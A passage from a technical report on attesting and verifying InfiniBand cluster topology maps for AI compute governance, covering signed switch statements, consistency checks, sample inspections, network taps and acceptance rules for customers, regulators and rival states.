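However, the software on each switch would be simpler. A switch would report only on itself, so it would not need to calculate routes for the whole cluster or store every device's M_Key. The operator could keep using UFM on a server, with adaptive routing and SHARP, and would avoid the size limit of the subnet manager in MLNX-OS. NVIDIA would need to add the signing program and the neighbour exchange to its switches, but the subnet manager could stay almost unchanged.

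### Switches that cannot sign

Some switches can't run a signing program. Lenovo Press lists no network operating system for the externally managed QM8790 and QM9790. The QM9790 has 64 ports at 400 Gb/s, so it could fill any of the 48 switch positions in the example. The managed version, the QM9700, could probably run a signing program, but it may lack a TPM to protect the key.

If an operator can replace only some switches, it should replace the leaf switches first. Every link in the cluster has an end at one of the 32 leaf switches, so their statements would put at least one signature on all 2,048 links. The 16 spine switches would cover only the 1,024 leaf-to-spine links and provide no evidence about the servers. With signatures from the leaf switches alone, the verifier would have to flag every link, but it could still check the manager's map for missing ports.

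### Statements made at different times

A link can change between one switch's signature and another's. Suppose ...a001 signs at 09:00:03, its link to ...b001 fails at 09:00:05, and ...b001 signs at 09:00:07. The two statements about the link conflict, even though both were correct when signed.

Because every switch receives the same nonce, the verifier can place all the signatures within one window, such as 15 seconds, without relying on 48 separate clocks. At the example cluster's estimated rate of one interruption every two days, a genuine failure would fall inside that window in only about one round in 11,500. Unstable links could cause more disagreements, but these should usually disappear when the verifier repeats the request.

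The switches could also record every change in a port's state. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that designers may want to keep rare, important events and routine measurements in separate TPM registers, because a verifier needs every entry for a register to check any one of them. With port changes in their own register, ...b001 could send a short log showing that its port went down at 09:00:05. The verifier could check the log against the quote and compare it with the next statement from ...a001, which should record the same failure.

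## Verifying an attestation and deciding whether to accept it

The verifier receives a signed statement, a TPM quote, the measurement logs and a set of certificates. A computer can check the signatures and whether the map is internally consistent in seconds, but people have to compare the map with the building, which may take days. Many mismatches will have ordinary causes, such as a failed cable or a replaced card, so the verifier should decide in advance which ones to tolerate, and a cloud customer can tolerate far more than a rival government can.

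### The checks in order

Fedorkow and colleagues list the checks for a network device in order: the signature, the nonce, the log against the TPM's registers, the known-good values and the age of the evidence. They advise against trusting a device that fails any of these. The last four checks in the table are additions for a cluster map.

| Check | Sign of failure | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
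| Certificates | The chain does not lead to the manufacturer, or the serial number is unfamiliar | A repair replaced the machine, or an unregistered standby took over |
| Signature and nonce | The signature is invalid, the nonce is wrong or the reply is late | Software reformatted the quote, the reply belongs to an earlier request, or unstable links delayed the scan |
| Boot measurements | The log does not match the registers, or it contains an unknown hash | Part of the log is missing, or the operator installed an update that the verifier has not approved yet |
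| Hash of the map | The recomputed hash differs from the one in the quote | The transfer damaged the file or changed the order of the records |
| Internal consistency | A link has only one end, a route does not arrive, or the counts disagree | A cable failed during the scan, or a device replied too late |
| Purchase and installation records | A device or link appears in only one place | A technician replaced a card, a spare is in storage, or someone mistyped a record |
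| Changes over time | Devices come and go more often than expected, or without a repair record | The operator received a bad batch of cables or is expanding the cluster |

#### Signatures and software

A repair can explain an unfamiliar serial number, but it can't explain why the TPM's two certificates have different serial numbers. That mismatch may mean that one machine is passing on another's quote. The serial number may also be on a label on the device, in which case an inspector can confirm which machine signed.

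The quote has to arrive exactly as the TPM produced it. According to Fedorkow and colleagues, even converting it to another data format invalidates the signature. If a signature fails, the verifier should ask for the original file before suspecting a more serious problem.

If the registers for the early boot stages match the known values, the verifier can skip that part of the log, but it still needs the log for programs that start later. Some entries require judgement. Fedorkow and colleagues give the example of a machine that started from a removable drive, which some administrators would treat as a security violation and others as an authorised recovery from a fault. The verifier needs a written policy for such cases.

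#### The map itself

The verifier computes a hash from the nonce it sent and the statement it received, then compares it with the hash in the quote. If the two differ, the operator can resend the statement file, which should fix the mismatch if the file was damaged in transfer. If the operator cannot produce a matching file, the verifier should reject the statement.

The next test is whether the map describes a possible network. Every link has two ends, so the number of active ports should be twice the number of links. In the example cluster, this gives

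3,072 switch ports + 1,024 HCA ports = 4,096 = 2 × 2,048

An active port with nothing at the other end often means a reply was lost. NVIDIA's manager logs the links it removes because of timeouts, so the verifier can ask for that log. The manager can also drop devices that do not answer one type of query, even if they otherwise work normally. A repeat scan is a better test than the log, because a lost reply should rarely affect the same link twice, while a failed cable will stay missing until someone repairs it.

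The verifier then checks that every route reaches its destination. A switch's ordinary forwarding table gives one exit port for each destination, wherever the packet came from, so the verifier does not have to trace more than a million pairs of HCAs. For each of the 1,024 HCAs, it checks one entry in each of the 48 switches, or 49,152 entries in total. It starts at the leaf switch that serves the HCA and works outward, checking that each switch sends the packet to one already confirmed to deliver it. A loop is always a fault, but a dead end may be intentional if the operator claims that two groups have no route between them.

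An inspector can also check the wiring pattern. Each leaf switch should have 32 links to servers and two links to each of the 16 spine switches, and the eight HCAs in a server should connect to eight different leaf switches. A departure from this pattern could be a cabling mistake, but it gives the inspector a place to look.

These tests are good at catching errors and partial edits because each HCA appears in its own record, a link, a switch port, a partition and 48 forwarding tables. However, a program could generate a consistent map of a network that does not exist.

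#### Purchase and installation records

Suppose the operator bought 1,060 HCAs. The map lists 1,024, the storeroom holds 24 spares and the supplier confirms nine returns, which leaves three unaccounted for. They could be in another cluster or have been returned without a record, and an operator with good stock control should be able to find out which. An HCA on the map with no purchase record may have come from another site.

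Invoices from the seller and drawings from the cabling contractor are better evidence than the operator's copies. Some files that look like installation records are not independent. NVIDIA's *Topo File* describes a list of expected links that operators generate by scanning the network with ibdiagnet, so that list has the same weakness as a static topology file made from the live network.

The workbook in NVIDIA's *P2P File* is a more useful format. It has sheets for devices, links and each cable segment of connections that pass through patch panels. It can include rack positions, port numbers and cable part numbers, all of which an inspector can check by eye. It also has fields for login credentials, which the operator would have to remove before sharing the workbook.

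#### Changes over time

When a technician replaces a card, one GUID disappears from a switch port and another appears on the same port. The operator should have a repair ticket and either the old card or proof of its return. If the old GUID later appears elsewhere in the cluster, the technician may have moved a working card.

Failure rates help the verifier judge whether the number of changes is plausible. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's Llama 3 training run. In the example cluster, a 90-day quarter would bring about

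1,024 × 24 × 90 / 50,000 ≈ 44 failures

If failures are independent, most quarters should have between 31 and 57 of them. Many would be GPU faults that leave the map unchanged, so 60 replaced HCAs in one quarter would need an explanation. A bad batch of cards is possible, and the supplier could confirm it.

### A second reading of the network

An auditor can connect its own server to the network and scan from there. NVIDIA's *ibdiagnet InfiniBand Fabric Diagnostic Tool User Manual v2.21* lists functions for discovering the network, comparing topologies, and validating links and routes. If the scan finds 1,032 HCAs and the signed map lists 1,024, either eight HCAs joined between the two readings or the map omitted them. Repeating both readings within the same minute should show which happened.

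NVIDIA's recommended settings, M_Key protection level 2 and the SMP firewall, block this scan unless the operator makes an exception. An operator who refuses access may therefore just be following NVIDIA's advice.

NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Security* explains how to give ibdiagnet the operator's keys, either as a single shared key or as a directory of key files. If the operator leaves out one device's key, that device will not respond. But if the auditor has the key for the switch, the port that leads to the device should still appear as active, so an inspector would know which port to visit.

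The same keys would let the auditor reconfigure the network, so an operator has good reason to withhold them. Protection level 1 avoids this problem because it allows settings to be read but not changed. NVIDIA's manager has supported level 1 together with a separate key for each port since version 5.23.0. During an audit, the operator could switch to level 1 and keep the SMP firewall on for every server except the auditor's, so that tenants still couldn't read the network's settings.

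The auditor could also query subnet administration. The manager allows this by default, but the operator can block queries for device and port records with the option NVIDIA added in 2026, or turn subnet administration off. Blocking these queries matters less than blocking a scan, because the answers come from the manager's own records and would repeat any error in them.

A second scan can reveal an edited map or a manager that left devices out, but not a device that reports the same false GUID in both scans or a subnet that the auditor's server cannot reach. The auditor should choose where to connect, ideally at several leaf switches, so that the operator cannot steer the scan toward one part of the building.

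### Cable-validation tools

NVIDIA's Cable Validation Tool collects reports from programs called cable agents, so it does not seem to depend on the subnet manager's map. The agents report to a central collector when a link changes and otherwise every 10 minutes. The tool compares the reports with a file of expected connections, and NVIDIA lists the faults it can identify:

- A cable leads to the wrong device, or to the wrong port on the right device.
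- A cable leads to a device that is not in the file. This message can also mean that LLDP, a protocol for identifying neighbours, is off or failing.
- A port has a cable that is not in the file.
- A port has no cable where the file lists one.

Reports of extra cables are especially useful to a verifier because they can reveal unrecorded links. However, they cover only the devices that the tool monitors, and an unlisted switch would not have an agent.

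Version 1.7.1 of the tool supports 200 and 400 Gb/s switches that run MLNX-OS, and the 800 Gb/s Q3400-RA, though it cannot detect unstable links on the Q3400-RA. UFM can also validate a topology, but NVIDIA says this works only on 400 Gb/s networks so far. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cable Validation* describes a newer workflow that compares each device's neighbours with the planned cabling in Nautobot, an inventory database. NVIDIA calls it experimental and recommends it only for test or pilot sites.

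The operator runs all of these tools and usually supplies the file of expected connections. The tools are most useful if an inspector watches them run, loads a file from an independent source and then visits the ports with faults.

### Inspecting a sample of links

An inspector can check a recorded link by following the cable and reading the labels at both ends. At five minutes per cable, checking all 2,048 links in the example would take about 170 hours, while checking a random sample of 300 would take 25.

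Suppose 20 of the 2,048 recorded links are false, meaning that the cable is missing or leads somewhere else. The first check misses a false link with probability 2,028/2,048. If it does, 2,047 links remain, of which 2,027 are correct, and so on. The chance that 300 checks find at least one false link is

1 − (2,028/2,048) × (2,027/2,047) × … × (1,729/1,749) ≈ 0.96

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya and colleagues, uses a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the false share and *n* is the number of checks. It assumes that inspectors may check the same link twice, and it gives 94.7% here. The formula works best when the sample is a small part of the whole. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect a false share of 0.1% with 96% probability, but the example cluster has fewer than 3,200 links.

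The table shows how quickly the odds fall when only a few links are false.

| False links among 2,048 | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 49% |
| 2 | 10% | 27% | 74% |
| 20 | 63% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

A sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that the map is broadly correct, but poor evidence that two groups have no path between them, because a single link could connect them. If the false links stay in place, checking a new sample of 300 every quarter raises the chance of finding at least one of two false links from 27% in one audit to 72% over a year.

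The operator should sign the map before learning which links the inspectors will check. If neither side trusts the other to choose links at random, they could use the coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues describe for filling in fields in network packets. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and a formula combines them. Neither side can control the result, so they could use it to select the links.

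A false link can be an honest mistake rather than deception. If a technician swapped two cables during a repair, the inspector would find two false links that would be correct if they exchanged one end. The usual response would be to correct the record and check more links on the same switches.

### Finding links that nobody recorded

Inspectors who sample recorded links cannot find an unrecorded one, however many they check. If the map lists 2,048 real links and the building contains 2,060, all 2,048 checks will succeed. To find the other 12, the inspectors have to sample locations in the building rather than entries on the map.

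In the example cluster, every port on the 48 listed switches already has a recorded link. An unrecorded link would have to use another switch, an additional card or a spare port on an existing card. Suppose four of the 128 servers have an unrecorded cable. If inspectors look at the back of 32 randomly chosen servers, the chance of seeing at least one of these cables is

1 − (96/128) × (95/127) × (94/126) × (93/125) ≈ 0.69

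Looking at all 128 servers would find all four cables and could take less time than following 300 recorded links. But it covers only the servers the inspectors know about. They should also start from the floor plan, enter every room that could hold equipment, and account for each cable that leaves the room.

Other evidence can narrow the search. Purchase records may show more switches than the map does. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre performs and comparing that estimate with the declared work. They also propose interviews and whistleblower programmes, which could reveal equipment in another building. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

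### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it. It could show what a cable carries, whereas an inspector sees only where the cable goes. On an InfiniBand link, each packet contains the LIDs of its sender and destination. A LID missing from the map would suggest an unrecorded device. A packet on a link where the forwarding tables would not send it would suggest that the tables are wrong. Published tap designs are mostly for Ethernet, so a manufacturer would have to add support for InfiniBand packets.

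The cost of network taps depends mainly on the amount of traffic. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that a group of 256 GPUs serving users sends less than 1 Gb/s to the outside world. The example cluster would therefore send about 3 Gb/s, while its leaf-to-spine links can carry 409.6 Tb/s in each direction. Cankaya estimates that tapping all outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost. Tapping the optical links between GPUs would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%, and those taps would probably have to record random samples of traffic.

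Taps miss traffic that does not pass through them, so if the verifier taps only the leaf-to-spine links, two HCAs on the same leaf switch can communicate unseen. Simple optical splitters also do not work on copper cables, which are common inside racks, including for NVLink connections between GPUs. Cankaya expects the number of GPUs in these copper-connected groups to keep growing, which would make taps on outside connections and storage networks more important.

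For a claim about bandwidth between pods, taps on the permitted connections would measure the actual traffic. Inspectors would still have to confirm that no other connection exists.

### When to accept a statement

A verifier cannot tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was a fault or fraud. Cankaya warns that excusing every anomaly as a malfunction makes cheating less risky, while treating every bug as a violation will soon cause the agreement to collapse. The parties should test the system in advance to learn which false alarms are common, and agree on how to investigate the rest. A sensible order is a new scan, then a written explanation with records, then an inspection.

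#### A cloud customer

A cloud customer mainly wants to know whether it is getting the servers and connections it paid for. A customer renting 16 servers with 128 HCAs can read the GUIDs on those servers, find them in the statement and measure the bandwidth between the servers. It does not need the rest of the map, which would reveal information about other customers.

The customer can reasonably accept a statement signed with a TPM key if it lists all 128 HCAs, the partition contains no unknown devices and the measured speeds match the contract. If an HCA is missing, the customer should request a repair and perhaps a refund. If the contract also promises strong isolation from other customers, an independent auditor should check the whole network's settings, because the customer's tests cannot rule out every connection to those customers.

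#### A domestic regulator

A regulator can demand records, send inspectors and penalise false statements. It may also be willing to trust certificates from NVIDIA and the server's manufacturer. It should require evidence about the subnet manager's software, from a confidential virtual machine or a signing switch if possible, and compare the attested topology with suppliers' records.

The regulator can handle unresolved mismatches by calculating a range. The lower limit counts only confirmed HCAs. The upper limit adds everything that the unexplained ports could plausibly lead to. Suppose a map has 1,000 confirmed HCAs and 24 active ports with no known neighbour. If each port leads to one HCA, the total is 1,024. If each leads to a 64-port switch with HCAs on its other 63 ports, the total is

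1,000 + 24 × 63 = 2,512

Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, which would apply above roughly 100,000 GPUs, the regulator could accept either total and ask the operator to fix the ports. Under a threshold of 2,000 GPUs, it should inspect the ports before accepting a total. If even the lower bound on the GPU count is above the threshold, the operator has to report the cluster, and the remaining mismatches affect only the details.

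This range covers only the mapped network. Before accepting a claim that a cluster is below a threshold, the regulator should also search the building for other subnets, at least when the operator first registers. Later visits could be unannounced and use random samples.

#### Rival states

Rival states may not trust each other's chips, or a shared supplier. A government that suspects NVIDIA of cooperating with its rival gains little from a certificate that NVIDIA signed. Cankaya considers it impractical to build a complex processor that both sides can trust, and recommends that a state treat any chip it did not make as untrusted, even after an inspection.

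Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for outside connections that avoids this problem:

1. The verifier's tap hashes the traffic that enters and leaves the site, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. A fibre splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap is not leaking data.
3. The operator's own equipment forwards the hashes on a fixed schedule, so that the tap cannot hide information in their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes did not change.

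Each side relies only on its own processors and on the splitters. The simplest splitters are fused strands of glass, which both sides can examine under a microscope.

The verifier can later choose hashes at random and ask for the original data behind them to be checked. In Cankaya's wider design, this check happens in an isolated facility with at least three computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result leaves the facility only if the computers agree. The same facility could check a topology map for consistency and report whether it passed, without showing the verifier the map.

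The design records only traffic in and out of the site, so it misses traffic between GPUs. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could hide about 40 Mbit/s in the text it sends to users, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Repeating the computations exactly could expose this, and Cankaya and colleagues point to recent progress on doing so. They have not yet tested the device in hardware, and it works only if guards and sensors rule out other connections.

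For rival states, the subnet manager's signed map is therefore best treated as the operator's declaration. The verifier would use it to decide which cables to inspect and where to install taps, and would accept it only if the results agree with it. Cankaya assumes a cheater who wants to stay hidden. Such a cheater is deterred if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

A 27% chance of detection might be enough when a violation would bring little benefit, but not when it could give a state a decisive military advantage. In that case, the states would need to inspect every cable between pods, monitor the site continuously and use their intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres.

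They should also agree on what happens if one side refuses an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state does not cooperate, and suggest that an AI agreement could define refusal as a violation in itself.
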